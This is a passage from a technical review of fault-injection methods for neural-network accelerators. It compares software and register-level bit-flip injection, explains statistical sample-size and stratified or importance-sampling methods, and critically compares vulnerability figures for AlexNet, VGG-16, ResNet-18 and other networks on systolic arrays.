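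They then tested the calculated probabilities against simulations. For one synthetic layer with a 7×7 kernel, they simulated a flip of every bit in every flip-flop in every cycle, for a total of 2.6 billion faults. This took 216,000 processor hours. For layers from four real networks, they simulated 332,000 randomly chosen faults each. The calculated and simulated probabilities had a correlation of 0.9998.

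That number is less impressive than it looks. It compares the shares of faults that landed on input activations, weights, outputs and control, which depend mostly on how many flip-flops of each kind the chip has, and doesn't measure how much damage the faults did. The largest errors, 6.4%, came from fully connected layers, which used only 74% of the hardware on average. With measured hardware use, the error fell to at most 4.0%.

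In a second test, Tyagi and colleagues measured how faults affect accuracy by simulating all of CifarNet, a small CIFAR-10 classifier, and ResNet-18 at register-transfer level, with 20 images. They compared the resulting resiliency accuracy (the expected accuracy given that a fault has occurred) with two estimates from Thales. One assumed the array was always busy, and the other used the measured share of the hardware in use, 26% for CifarNet and 37% for ResNet-18.

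| Network | Simulated resiliency accuracy | Estimate with measured use | Estimate assuming full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CifarNet | 93.05% | 92.40% | 89.01% |
| ResNet-18 | 88.45% | 87.04% | 82.82% |

The estimates were 0.7% and 1.6% too low when the formula included measured register use, and 4.3% and 6.4% too low when it didn't, because it then counted harmless strikes on idle registers as dangerous.

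These percentages are relative to total accuracy, not to the accuracy lost to faults. Since no network can be more than 100% accurate, faults cannot have lowered CifarNet's accuracy by more than 7.0 points or ResNet-18's by more than 11.6. The better estimate overstated the loss by at least 9% for CifarNet and 12% for ResNet-18, and the estimate that assumed full use of the array overstated it by at least 58% and 49%. A designer who wants to know the loss therefore needs to measure how much of the array the network uses, which takes only a fault-free simulation.

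### How large is the gap?

Tyagi and colleagues next compared Thales with ordinary software injection, using PyTorchFI. They tested AlexNet and MobileNet on CIFAR-10, as well as the object detector YOLOv3, and modelled two accelerators, their systolic array and NVDLA.

Faults caused much larger losses with Thales than with software injection. AlexNet lost 0.7% of its accuracy with software injection and 11.4% with Thales, about 16 times as much. With software injection, YOLOv3 lost 1.2 points of mean average precision, the usual score for object detectors. It lost 8.2% with Thales, about seven times as much. MobileNet lost 12.0% with Thales.

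Nearly all of the gap came from the global control registers. When Tyagi and colleagues assumed that these registers never fail, the resiliency accuracy rose by more than 10% and slightly exceeded the software estimate for every network. Software injection therefore overstated the harm from the remaining faults. The researchers attribute this to the method exaggerating how much of the computation a flipped weight affects.

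The gap's significance for silent corruption depends on how often control faults crash the accelerator, since a crash is not silent. Tyagi and colleagues assume that a fault in global control generally causes a crash, which they count as zero accuracy because the user gets no answer. Their simulations of the systolic array are consistent with this assumption, with 6.86% of faults crashing CifarNet and 7.13% crashing ResNet-18. CifarNet lost at most 7.0 points of accuracy, so if those crashes counted as zero accuracy, they account for nearly all of the loss.

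Tyagi and colleagues cite He and colleagues' NVDLA study for the claim that control faults usually crash the chip. In that study, however, faults in global control produced wrong outputs far more often than time-outs. If most control faults produce wrong outputs in a working system, software injection greatly understates silent corruption. If most of them crash it, the software figures for silent corruption are roughly right or a little too high, but they leave out the crashes. The NVDLA simulations ended too early to show which is true.

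Correcting only some of the errors can make the estimate worse. Tyagi and colleagues also tried a version that correctly modelled the damage from each fault, including control faults, but still treated every variable as equally likely to be hit. It underestimated the resiliency accuracy in every case, because it gave the control registers far more weight than their small number justifies.

### Do the levels rank designs in the same order?

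An engineer choosing between two designs may not mind if every vulnerability estimate is five times too high, as long as the safer design still gets the lower one. Three comparisons show how often the choice of measure changes that order. Each pairs a measure that takes little compute and injects faults in software with a more detailed one that injects them in hardware.

| Study | What was compared | Pairs in the opposite order |
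|---|---|---|
| Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos | Ten programs on an Arm processor | 13 of 45 (29%) |
| Yang and colleagues | Eleven programs on a GPU | 23 of 55 (42%) |
| Tonetto and colleagues | Ten image classifiers on an 8×8 systolic array | 7 of 45 (16%) |

Ranking the programs at random would put about half of the pairs in the wrong order, so getting 42% wrong is little better than chance.

*GPU Reliability Assessment*, by Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues, compared two fault-injection tools on closely matched Nvidia GPUs. One flipped bits in a simulated GPU's registers and caches, and the other flipped bits in the results of instructions on a real GPU. The simulations took 1,258 machine-days and the software injections took 10. In the software injections, LUD, a matrix-factorisation program, had a 74% chance of silent corruption and appeared to be the program most in need of protection,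 but its rate in the simulated hardware was extremely low.

Much of the disagreement comes from unused registers. GPUs have very large register files that many programs barely fill, and software injection never hits an unused register. But the rankings agreed no better when Yang and colleagues compared only faults in the register file, and for faults in the caches, 58% of the pairs were in the opposite order.

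A bit flip injected in software affects the result of one instruction, whereas a real flip stays in the register and corrupts every later instruction that reads it. Software injection on a GPU can therefore make a fault reach too few calculations. Flipping a weight in PyTorch makes it reach too many.

These were general programs for tasks such as image processing and physics simulation. Neural networks on a systolic array are more regular, and the software ranking held up better for them. In Tonetto and colleagues' results, software injection changed the top class in 2.98% of runs on average, compared with 0.55% at register-transfer level. Software injection overestimated the rate for every network, by factors ranging from 1.6 to 11. The two largest factors were for the only two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. As a result, both transformers looked far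 more vulnerable than MobileNetV2 under software injection, but slightly less vulnerable at register-transfer level.

Among the eight convolutional networks, only five of the 28 pairs changed order, and the software figures within each of those pairs differed by at most a factor of 2.2. The register-level figures cover only the array, so they omit the global control faults that had such a large effect in Thales.

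### Protection can look better than it is

Comparing a design with a protected version of itself is harder, because the protection changes how the program uses the hardware. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos added error detection to a program that computes cryptographic hashes. The protected program repeats instructions and encodes its data so that a mismatch reveals a fault. When faults were injected into the values the program was using, vulnerability fell from 73.0% to 19.2%, but when they were injected anywhere in the processor's main storage structures, it rose from 2.3% to 3.0%.

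Most of the rise came from crashes, which they attribute to the protected program taking 2.1 times as long to run. The added risk is greater than the difference between the two percentages, because an AVF is a rate per fault and a longer run collects more faults. The chance that a strike spoils one execution of the program rose by a factor of about 1.3 × 2.1, or 2.7.

Yang and colleagues found something similar on GPUs when they ran every calculation three times and took a majority vote. With software injection, this appeared to remove all silent corruption. Some remained when they injected faults into simulated hardware, because a fault can hit a finished result in a cache before the GPU writes it to memory. Crashes also became more common for most of the programs.

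Only one of these comparisons tests protection for neural networks, and it concerns permanent faults. In *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024) tested three techniques that limit how large activations can become. They flipped bits in the networks' weights and activations in software, and separately forced single bits in a GPU's registers and arithmetic units to stay at 0 or 1.

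Flipping single bits in the weights changed the predicted class in at most 10% of cases and never crashed the program. The GPU faults changed the class in up to 31% of cases and caused a crash in up to 47.5%. The best technique also changed. The following accuracies are for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 with similar rates of wrong bits, about one in 100,000.

| Version of MobileNetV2 | Flips in the weights (software) | Faults in the GPU's arithmetic units |
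|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 66.56% | 34.32% |
| Adaptive Clipper | 72.45% | 49.11% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 81.63% | 60.63% |
| Ranger | 69.37% | 68.47% |

Swap ReLU6 performed best in the software tests, but Ranger kept the network more accurate when the arithmetic units were faulty. Esposito and colleagues also ranked the techniques by how often a fault changed the predicted class, but their paper reports that ranking inconsistently. The results section lists Swap ReLU6 as best for software flips and Adaptive Clipper as best for GPU faults, while the conclusion reverses them. In both versions, the best technique differs between the two kinds of fault. A stuck bit causes repeated errors, so the result may not carry over to a single transient flip.

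Thales provides some evidence on transient faults. Tyagi and colleagues ran an automated search for networks that recognise human actions from video and body-pose data, once guided by Thales and once by software injection. Measured with Thales, the four best networks from the Thales-guided search had a resiliency accuracy 9.0% higher on average than the four best from the other search. This isn't an independent test, because Thales also guided one of the searches.

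### When a cheap method is enough

Software injection works best for questions where the hardware affects every option equally, such as which bits of a number are most dangerous to flip. Huang and colleagues compared their tool with Saca-FI on VGG-16 in 32-bit floating point, flipping one bit of a random activation at a time. With both tools, most of the wrong classifications came from flips in the high exponent bits. With several flips at once, accuracy also declined similarly in both. Huang and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to the dataflow and to how software maps the network onto the array.

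It can also identify the more vulnerable of two convolutional networks if the difference is large. In Tonetto and colleagues' figures, it always ranked two networks correctly when its estimates for them differed by more than a factor of 2.2, although eight networks on one small array are too few to establish a general rule.

On GPUs, knowing how heavily programs use the hardware helps predict which has the lower AVF. Among 253 pairs of kernels (the parts of a program that run on the GPU), Yang and colleagues found 40 in which one kernel had both the lower software figure and the lower hardware use, and that kernel had the lower AVF every time. When the kernel with the lower software figure uses more of the hardware, the two effects oppose each other, and only a simulation can show which is stronger.

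Software injection can accurately reproduce flips in an accelerator's data registers if it follows the hardware's error patterns, as He and colleagues showed for NVDLA. With ENFOR-SA, injecting a flip at the register level takes only 6% more time than injecting one in software, so speed is no longer a strong reason to flip random tensor values when the array's hardware description is available. Gemmini's description is public, but companies seldom publish theirs. Outsiders who study a commercial chip have to use a model of it, inject faults through its software, or expose the chip to a particle beam.

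## How many injected faults are enough?

Even the fastest injection tools cannot test every possible fault in a large network. Tyagi and colleagues count about 3.5 billion fault sites in MobileNet, where a site is one bit of a weight, an activation or a control setting. Measuring the effect of a fault at one site means running a whole set of test images. At one second per site, testing every site would take 111 years.

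Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, tested every fault in the weights of ResNet-20, a small CIFAR-10 classifier. They forced each of the 32 bits of its 268,346 weights to 0 and then to 1, which makes 17,174,144 permanent faults, and ran 10,000 images under each. The tests took 37 days, and 1.16% of the faults caused a wrong prediction. Half of the faults had no effect because they forced a bit to the value it already had, so about 2.3% of the actual bit flips caused a wrong prediction.

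For larger networks, researchers inject a random sample of faults and estimate the rate from it.

### The sample-size formula

Most studies take their sample size from Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, who pointed out that experimenters routinely chose faults at random without ever stating how far to trust the result. Their formula is

$$n=\frac{N}{1+e^2\cdot\dfrac{N-1}{t^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

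where n is the number of faults to inject, N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, and p is the share of faults expected to cause a failure. The value of t depends on the confidence level: 1.96 for 95% and 2.58 for 99%. A 95% confidence level means that if researchers repeated the campaign many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

The formula treats each injection as an independent trial that fails with probability p. After n injections, the measured failure rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n), and the margin of error e is t times that. Solving for n gives t²p(1−p)/e². The rest of the formula corrects for sampling from a finite list of faults.

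Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers usually set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For 95% confidence and a margin of 5 percentage points,

$$n\approx\frac{1.96^2\times 0.25}{0.05^2}\approx 385$$

For 99% confidence and a margin of 1 point, the result is about 16,600.

The number of faults to inject hardly depends on the size of the network. The formula gives a sample of 16,625 for the 17 million possible faults in ResNet-20's weights, and 16,639 for the 141 million in MobileNetV2's.

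### Low failure rates

A margin of 5 points is of little use when the true rate is around 1%, as it often is for top-1 class changes. At that rate, 385 faults produce about four class changes, and the margin is

$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.01\times 0.99}{385}}\approx 0.010$$

or one point either way. The estimate is therefore 1% ± 1%. With so few events, the bell-curve approximation behind the formula is also poor. An exact calculation for four class changes in 385 runs gives a range from 0.3% to 2.6%. A design with a true rate of 2% would produce four or fewer class changes in about 12% of such campaigns, so an engineer could easily mistake it for one that is twice as safe.

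A researcher needs about 38,000 injected faults to reduce the margin of error to 0.1 percentage point when the true rate is 1%. If the margin stays at a tenth of the rate, each tenfold drop in the rate requires about ten times as many faults, so a true rate of 0.1% would need about 384,000.

Setting p to 0.5 can also waste runs. In *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues start with a small batch of faults, measure the failure rate, and use it as p to choose the size of the next batch. In one example on ResNet-20, they injected 670 faults and estimated a rate of 1.32% with a margin of error of 1.14 percentage points at 99% confidence. Another 206 faults brought the margin below their 1-point target. On average they needed 980 faults, compared with 16,625 for the standard formula. For a margin of 0.1 point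 they needed about 70,000, compared with 1.5 million.

This method can stop a campaign too early when failures are very rare. If the first batch contains no failures, the measured rate and the calculated margin are both zero, so the campaign stops. With a true rate of 0.1%, this would happen in about half of all campaigns that start with 670 faults. After zero failures in n runs, it is safer to conclude that the true rate is probably below 3/n, which is 0.45% for 670 runs.

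### Many images under the same fault

Cherezova and colleagues chose their sample sizes for 95% confidence and a 5-point margin of error in each layer, and ran 10,000 images under every fault. The 3.85 million runs in a layer with 385 faults are not independent, because all the runs under one fault share the same flipped bit. A flip in a low bit may change none of the 10,000 answers, while a flip in a high bit may change thousands. Running more images measures the effect of each sampled fault more precisely, but gives no information about unsampled faults.

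The extra images add less information when a harmful fault affects more of them. Let φ be the average share of images whose class a harmful fault changes. When failures are rare, running every image under one fault gives at most as much information as about 1/φ independent runs. In Bellarmino and colleagues' experiment with permanent faults, φ was about one half for ResNet-18, so each fault was equivalent to about two independent runs. For LeNet on CIFAR-10, φ was about 5%, so each fault was equivalent to up to about twenty.

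If a layer has an AVF of 1% and φ is one half, the 95% margin of error with 385 injected faults depends on the number of images.

| Campaign | Margin |
|---|---|
| 385 faults, one random image each | 1.0 point |
| 385 faults, the same 10,000 images under each | 0.7 points |
| 3.85 million faults, one random image each | 0.01 points |

Using a new fault for every run gives the smallest margin of error for a given number of runs. Tonetto and colleagues came close to this by injecting 500 faults per layer for each image, nearly 42 million in total, so their 640 images may be the weaker part of the sample.

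The choice of images can strongly affect the measured rate of class changes. Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, tested two vision transformers on GPUs in a neutron beam, using the 32 images on which each network was most confident, the 32 on which it was least confident, and random batches of 32. The rate varied by up to a factor of ten depending on the images, and they warn that small random sets can substantially underestimate it.

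### What a pooled sample says about one layer

A sample of faults drawn from the whole network can estimate its overall failure rate but may give a poor estimate for any single layer. The first layer of ResNet-20 has 432 of the 268,346 weights, so only 27 of the 16,625 faults land in it. The estimate for that layer is zero if none of the 27 causes a failure and 3.7% if one does.

Ruospo and colleagues trace the problem to the formula's assumption that every fault has the same chance of causing a failure. This assumption is harmless when estimating only the network's overall failure rate, but it fails when a researcher uses the same sample to find the most vulnerable layer or bit, because the chances differ between layers and bits. They recommend applying the formula separately to each group of faults being compared.

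They tried this on ResNet-20 with a target of 1 point at 99% confidence, and checked the results against their exhaustive run.

| Groups | Faults injected | Average margin per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 16,625 | 1.57 points |
| Each layer | 307,650 | 0.19 points |
| Each bit position in each layer, p = 0.5 | 4,885,760 | 0.06 points |
| Each bit position in each layer, p estimated from the weights | 207,837 | 0.08 points |

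Sampling each bit position in each layer as a separate group takes almost 5 million faults, 28% of the exhaustive campaign. Sampling saves very little when a group is small. In the first layer, for example, each bit position has 864 possible faults, and the formula gives a sample size of 821.

The method in the last row of the table avoids most of these injections by replacing p = 0.5 with an estimate for each bit position. Ruospo and colleagues calculated how much flipping a bit in each position changes the network's weights on average, then scaled the result to a value between 0 and 0.5. Flipping the lowest mantissa bits barely changes a weight, so their p is near zero and their sample is very small.

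### Stratified sampling

Dividing the faults into groups, called strata, can also reduce the number of injections needed to estimate the overall rate. The researcher estimates the rate in each stratum, then averages the estimates, weighting each by its stratum's share of all faults. Cukier, Powell and Arlat applied this method to fault-tolerant computers in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (1999).

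Suppose flips in bit 30 of a 32-bit number change the predicted class 30% of the time, and flips in the other 31 bits never do. The overall rate is 0.3 ÷ 32, or 0.94%. With random sampling across all bits, a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 35,700 faults, of which about one in 32 lands in bit 30. If the researcher already knows that the other bits are harmless, about 790 faults in bit 30 give the same margin.

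In practice the researcher has to check the other bits. If about 3,000 faults spread over them caused no failures, the 3/n rule would show that they add less than 0.1 percentage point to the failure rate. The whole campaign would then take fewer than 4,000 faults, about a ninth of the original number.

### Importance sampling

Tyagi and colleagues face a different difficulty because their resiliency accuracy weights each site by its probability of being hit, and those probabilities vary enormously. They draw K sites at random, where q_j is the chance of drawing site j, and calculate

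$$\widehat{\text{RA}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_{X_k}A_{X_k}}{q_{X_k}}$$

Here X_k is the k-th site drawn, p is the probability that a fault strikes that site, and A is the network's accuracy when it does. Dividing by q corrects for drawing some sites more often than others. The average approaches the true value for any q that can draw every site, but some choices of q need far more draws than others.

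Suppose there are 1,000 sites and the accuracy is 75% whichever site is hit. Ten sites each have a 5% probability of being hit, and the other 990 share the remaining 50%. With uniform sampling, q is 1/1,000 for every site, so drawing one of the ten adds 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.75 = 37.5 to the sum, while drawing any other site adds about 0.38. A sample of 100 sites contains one of the ten on average. If it contains none, the estimate is 38%, and if it contains two, the estimate is 112%, which is impossible for an accuracy.

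Tyagi and colleagues saw this happen. After several thousand uniform samples, the estimates for AlexNet, MobileNet and YOLOv3 were still well above 100%.

Importance sampling more often draws the sites that contribute most to the sum. If q equals p, every draw in the example adds 0.75, so a single sample gives the right answer. In a real network, A varies between sites, so several samples are still needed. The ideal q would be proportional to p × A, but calculating it requires the sum that the researcher wants to estimate.

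Tyagi and colleagues therefore tried two approximations. One sets q equal to p, as if the accuracy were the same at every site. The other adds a rough guess that accuracy falls by 15% for a flip in the highest exponent bit, by 8% for a flip in any of the next four, and not at all for the rest. A bad guess slows the calculation but does not bias the result.

The version with the bit guess converged fastest, followed by the simpler version. Both were faster than an earlier method that draws each value in proportion to the number of multiply-accumulate operations it takes part in and doesn't account for how many flip-flops of each type the chip has. For the three larger networks, the reference value came from 500,000 randomly chosen sites, because testing every site was impossible.

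Their test counted an estimate as converged once it was within 0.3% of the reference. That is precise enough for measuring accuracy, but less so for measuring the loss of accuracy. If faults lower a network's accuracy by only one point, an error of 0.3 points is almost a third of the loss.

### Grouping values by what a flip does to them

As the earlier table of bit-30 flips showed, the damage from a flip also depends on the value it hits. The TreeFI method of Bires and colleagues uses this to form strata. For each layer and bit position, it works as follows:

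1. Run the network without faults and record how often each value occurs.
2. Calculate how much the flip would change each value, and use a regression tree to split the range of values into intervals where the change is similar. A regression tree is an algorithm that looks for the best places to cut. It produced at most about 15 intervals.
3. Give each interval a risk score r between 0 and 1, based on the average size of the change compared with the largest normal value in the layer.
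4. Divide the injections among the intervals in proportion to W√(r(1−r)), where W is the share of values in the interval.
5. Measure the failure rate in each interval and average the rates, weighted by W.

The square root in step 4 is largest when r is 0.5. An interval where flips are almost certainly harmless or almost certainly harmful needs few injections because the outcomes hardly vary.

Bires and colleagues compared TreeFI with the data-aware method of Ruospo and colleagues, using a target margin of error of 1 percentage point at 99% confidence. For activations in ResNet8, TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, while the older method needed 740,354 injections and over seven hours. Across five networks, TreeFI used 44.9 times fewer injections for activations on average, and 72.1 times fewer for the vision transformer DeiT-Small. For weights, it used 11.2 times fewer on average.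 Weights vary less than activations, so the intervals reduce the number of injections less. The older method was also designed for weights, which makes it a weaker baseline for activations.

The largest savings depend on how large a change must be before TreeFI counts it as risky. With the most cautious of the four settings for this threshold, the savings for activations ranged from about 6 to 15 times.

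Bires and colleagues checked TreeFI against their exhaustive campaign on ResNet8, which used 5,000 images. Over 15 runs with different random seeds, TreeFI's average errors stayed within the 1-point target, and it identified the same most vulnerable layers and bits as the exhaustive campaign. The researchers also tried 88 combinations of settings, of which 60 met the target for every layer and bit. The other 28 failed because they made the risk score jump too sharply from 0 to 1, which left some intervals with too few injections.

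No exhaustive result exists for the transformers. On DeiT-Tiny, the older method finished only the first three layers, and the two methods initially gave somewhat different rates there. The rates matched once Bires and colleagues weighted the older method's results by how often each value occurs.

### Calculating part of the answer

Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues (2024), in *DeepVigor+*, avoid simulating most faults individually. They work out how large an error at a neuron's output must be to change the predicted class, then calculate what share of bit flips would cause an error that large.

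For a neuron in a convolutional layer, the tool flips the same bit in all the inputs at once and multiplies each change by its weight. Repeating this for all 32 bits gives every error that a single input flip could cause. The tool sorts these errors into ranges bounded by powers of two, up to 1,024 in either direction. It then adds trial errors to the neuron's output and runs the rest of the network to find the smallest positive and negative errors that change the predicted class. If errors between −8 and 16 leave the class unchanged and 97% of the possible errors lie in that range, the neuron's vulnerability is 3%.

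To reduce the work further, the tool analyses only a random selection of channels in each layer and a few neurons in each channel. It needed 14.9 to 26.9 times fewer simulations than the data-aware method and took minutes on a GPU.

Ahmadilivani and colleagues compared the full analysis with exhaustive injection in the weights of 15% of the channels in six networks. The average error per channel was between 0.82 and 0.98 percentage points, just under their limit of 1 point. For a channel whose true vulnerability is 1%, an error of that size is nearly as large as the vulnerability itself, although overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel when averaged over many channels.

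The tool's overall figure also counts every layer equally, regardless of how long the layer runs, and assumes that a wrong weight corrupts a whole output channel. A designer who wants the AVF of an output-stationary array would have to replace both assumptions.

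## How do AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 compare?

One experiment tested all three networks in the same fault simulator. A single fault changed the top predicted class in 4.3% of runs for AlexNet, 3.0% for VGG-16 and 1.5% for ResNet-18. This order fits the common view that newer, deeper networks tolerate faults better. But the samples were probably small, and other studies tested different versions of the networks on different hardware.

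### How the networks are built

The original AlexNet applies local response normalisation, which shrinks extreme values, after the first two of its five convolutional layers. PyTorch's version leaves this step out, so papers that test "AlexNet" may differ in whether their network has this protection.

VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in a chain where each layer's only input is the previous layer's output. All its kernels are 3×3, and the original has no normalisation. Versions for small images often have fewer fully connected layers. *FT-ClipAct*, a study of how networks perform when many bits are flipped at once, used a VGG-16 with only one.

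ResNet-18 has one convolutional layer followed by eight blocks of two convolutional layers each. A skip connection adds each block's input to its output. Batch normalisation follows every convolution, but chip software usually merges the normalisation's fixed constants into the convolution weights, so no separate step remains that could absorb an error. The network then averages each of its 512 final channels to one number, and a single fully connected layer turns these numbers into class scores.

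The fully connected layers affect vulnerability mainly through the time they take. The running time of a layer on an N×N output-stationary array is

$$\text{cycles}=T\cdot(M+2N-2)$$

where M is the number of MACs per output and T is the number of tiles. Cherezova and colleagues count the tiles by dividing both the output positions and the output channels by N, rounding each result up, and multiplying the two. A fully connected layer has only one position, so each of its tiles fills a single row. AlexNet's first fully connected layer has 4,096 outputs with 9,216 MACs each, which takes 86 × 9,310 or about 800,000 cycles on a 48×48 array. All five convolutional layers together take about 370,000.

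The table applies the formula to the ImageNet versions of the networks, running one image at a time on that array.

| Network | Fully connected share of weights | Share of MACs | Share of cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96% | 8% | 77% |
| VGG-16 | 89% | 0.8% | 23% |
| ResNet-18 | 4% | 0.03% | 0.9% |

Cherezova and colleagues left fully connected layers out of their injections, which is reasonable for comparing layers but distorts a comparison of whole networks. Suppose the convolutional layers of both AlexNet and ResNet-18 have an AVF of 1%, and a flip in the busy row of a fully connected layer changes the class 3% of the time. Since that row is 1/48 of the array, the fully connected layer's AVF is about 0.06%. Weighted by cycles, the AVF of the whole network is 0.28% for AlexNet and 0.99% for ResNet-18, whereas counting only the convolutional layers gives 1% for both.

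This depends on the batch size. If the chip processes 48 images together, the fully connected layers fill all 48 rows and take up a much smaller share of the time per image.

### What a skip connection does to an error

If x is the input of a ResNet-18 block and F(x) is the result of its two convolutions, the block's output is

$$y=\text{ReLU}\big(F(x)+x\big)$$

An error e in the input changes the sum inside the brackets by

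$$e+\big[F(x+e)-F(x)\big]$$

A plain chain like VGG-16 passes on only the second part. In the earlier example, an activation that was 97 levels too high was multiplied by a weight of 20, and this changed the next layer's output by seven or eight levels. In ResNet-18, the original 97-level error also travels along the skip connection to the same position and channel of the block's output, so skip connections can preserve a large error for longer.

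Skip connections can also dilute an error. An 8-bit chip has to fit the sum of two 8-bit numbers back into 8 bits. If x and F(x) each use the full range, the chip typically makes each output level worth two input levels, which cuts the 97-level error to about 48. The skip connection also dilutes an error that starts inside the block, because it still delivers the correct x. When a flipped weight spoils 48 positions of a channel, the next layer receives x plus the error, whereas in VGG-16 it would receive only the spoiled values.

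Three of ResNet-18's eight blocks halve the height and width of the feature map, and their skip connections read only every second row and column. An error in the other three-quarters of positions can get past such a block only through its convolutions. Of the 56×56 positions in the first block, one in 64 has a skip route all the way to the final 7×7 feature map.

ResNet-18's final averaging step probably protects it more than its skip connections do. If one position in the last grid is 97 levels too high, the average of the grid's 49 positions rises by about two levels. In VGG-16, the same error enters 4,096 sums in the first fully connected layer, each with its own weight.

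Averaging helps much less against a flipped weight. A flip in the top row of a 48×48 array can corrupt 48 of the 49 positions in one channel. If each is ten levels too high, the average is 9.8 levels too high. The protection ResNet-18 gets from its final averaging step therefore depends on which register the particle strikes.

### The published figures

Taheri and colleagues reported the three-network experiment in their 2024 SAFFIRA paper. Pappalardo, Bellarmino and colleagues included it in an extended version, *SAFFIRA A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Systolic-Array DNN Accelerators* (2025). The table lists the experiment's results beside those of the other array studies of these networks. All percentages are top-1 class changes.

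| Network | Source | Images | Format and array | Where the faults land | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Pappalardo and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Integer, output-stationary, no size given | Values passing through the array | 4.3% |
| VGG-16 | Pappalardo and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Same | Same | 3.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Pappalardo and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Same | Same | 1.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Tonetto and colleagues | ImageNet | 8-bit, output-stationary, 8×8 | PE registers, including control bits, in convolutional layers | 0.64% |
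| ResNet-18 | Tonetto and colleagues | ImageNet | 8-bit, no array | Variables in software | 1.76% |
| AlexNet | Cherezova and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8-bit, output-stationary, 48×48 | PE registers and multipliers in convolutional layers | Charts by layer |
| VGG-11 | Cherezova and colleagues | ImageNet | Same | Same | Charts by layer |
| ResNet-18 | Cherezova and colleagues | ImageNet | Same | Same | Charts by layer |

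Cherezova and colleagues do not give numerical values for the layer AVFs. Their VGG network is VGG-11, which has eight convolutional layers, and they use VGG-16 only in their speed test. They cite Saca-FI for the low AVF of fully connected layers but give no figure for any network. The 3.0% is therefore the only VGG-16 result from a systolic array in the table. The 88.45% that Tyagi and colleagues report for ResNet-18 is the accuracy remaining after a fault, so it can't go in the same column.

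Pappalardo and colleagues say they repeated the injections to reach 95% confidence and a 1-point margin of error, which would take about 9,600 faults with the usual formula. Their percentages suggest far fewer for VGG-16 and ResNet-18. All eight figures for these two networks, across four output criteria, are multiples of 0.5, as 200 runs per network would produce. If every final digit were equally likely, this would happen by chance about once in 390,000 times.

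With 200 runs per network, VGG-16's 3.0% would be six class changes and ResNet-18's 1.5% would be three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 3.0% and 1.5% would require about 1,500 faults per network.

The other criteria in the same experiment don't help compare the networks, because some results contradict the definitions. SDC-5 rates run from 23.0% to 40.0%, although every SDC-5 is also an SDC-1 and the SDC-1 rates are below 5%. For VGG-16, 84.5% of runs changed the top class's confidence by more than 20%, but only 46.5% changed it by more than 10%. ResNet-18 has the same problem, with 82% and 16.5%.

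There is also a mislabelled column in the 2024 version. Its heading is "AVF", and it lists 7.1 × 10⁻² for AlexNet, 1.9 × 10⁻³ for VGG-16 and 1.6 × 10⁻³ for ResNet-18. A reader could conclude that AlexNet's AVF is 7.1%, 44 times ResNet-18's. The text of the same paper calls the quantity the average faulty distance (AFD), and the 2025 version corrects the heading. For one run, the faulty distance is

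$$\text{FD}=\left(1-\frac{G\cdot F}{\lVert G\rVert\,\lVert F\rVert}\right)\cdot(c_F-c_G)$$

where G and F are the lists of class probabilities from the golden and faulty runs, and c_G and c_F are the numbers of the winning classes. The first factor grows as the two lists become less alike. The second is the difference between two class numbers, and those are arbitrary labels. A change from class 2 to class 9 counts seven times as much as a change from class 2 to class 3, and a change from 9 to 2 counts as negative. Positive and negative distances can cancel, and in the LeNet-5 experiments the average came out below zero. It is not a probability and says little about which network is safer.

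Two earlier results support the order of the 4.3%, 3.0% and 1.5%. When Laskar and colleagues flipped bits in layer outputs on ImageNet, the class changed in 3.4% of runs for VGG-16 and 1.7% for ResNet-50, counting only images the networks had classified correctly. Later results for 8-bit networks, collected by Li and colleagues, were 0.8% for AlexNet and 0.15% for VGG19, a longer relative of VGG-16. Neither experiment modelled an array, but each either used far more than 200 runs or covered several networks in one set-up. Together they make the order AlexNet, VGG, ResNet more believable than it would be from the SAFFIRA sample alone, though the size of the gaps is still uncertain.

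### Are deeper networks safer?

The best data for this comparison come from Tonetto and colleagues, who tested ten ImageNet networks on the same 8×8 array. The table also shows which ones have skip connections.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Skip connections | Software injection | AVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 million | 71.6% | In most blocks | 2.67% | 1.00% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 5.0 million | 72.2% | Yes | 9.95% | 0.91% |
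| DeiT-Small | 22.0 million | 80.1% | Yes | 9.02% | 0.85% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 69.4% | Yes | 1.76% | 0.64% |
| GoogLeNet | 6.6 million | 69.8% | No | 0.97% | 0.61% |
| ShuffleNet | 7.4 million | 75.3% | For half the channels | 2.11% | 0.60% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 80.2% | Yes | 0.97% | 0.34% |
| InceptionV3 | 27.2 million | 77.1% | No | 0.76% | 0.29% |
| ResNeXt64 | 83.5 million | 82.8% | Yes | 1.02% | 0.19% |
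| ResNeXt32 | 88.8 million | 82.5% | Yes | 0.60% | 0.11% |

Among the eight convolutional networks, those with more parameters generally had lower AVFs, a pattern that held in 26 of the 28 possible pairs. Depth alone does not explain this, because MobileNetV2 has 53 layers, about as many as ResNet-50, but a seventh of the parameters and three times the AVF. A network with more channels may depend less on any one of them.

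Accuracy is an equally plausible explanation. The more accurate network had the lower AVF in 24 of the 28 pairs, and more accurate networks often have a larger gap between their top two scores. There are only eight networks, and size and accuracy rise together across them, so the data can't separate the effects of size and accuracy.

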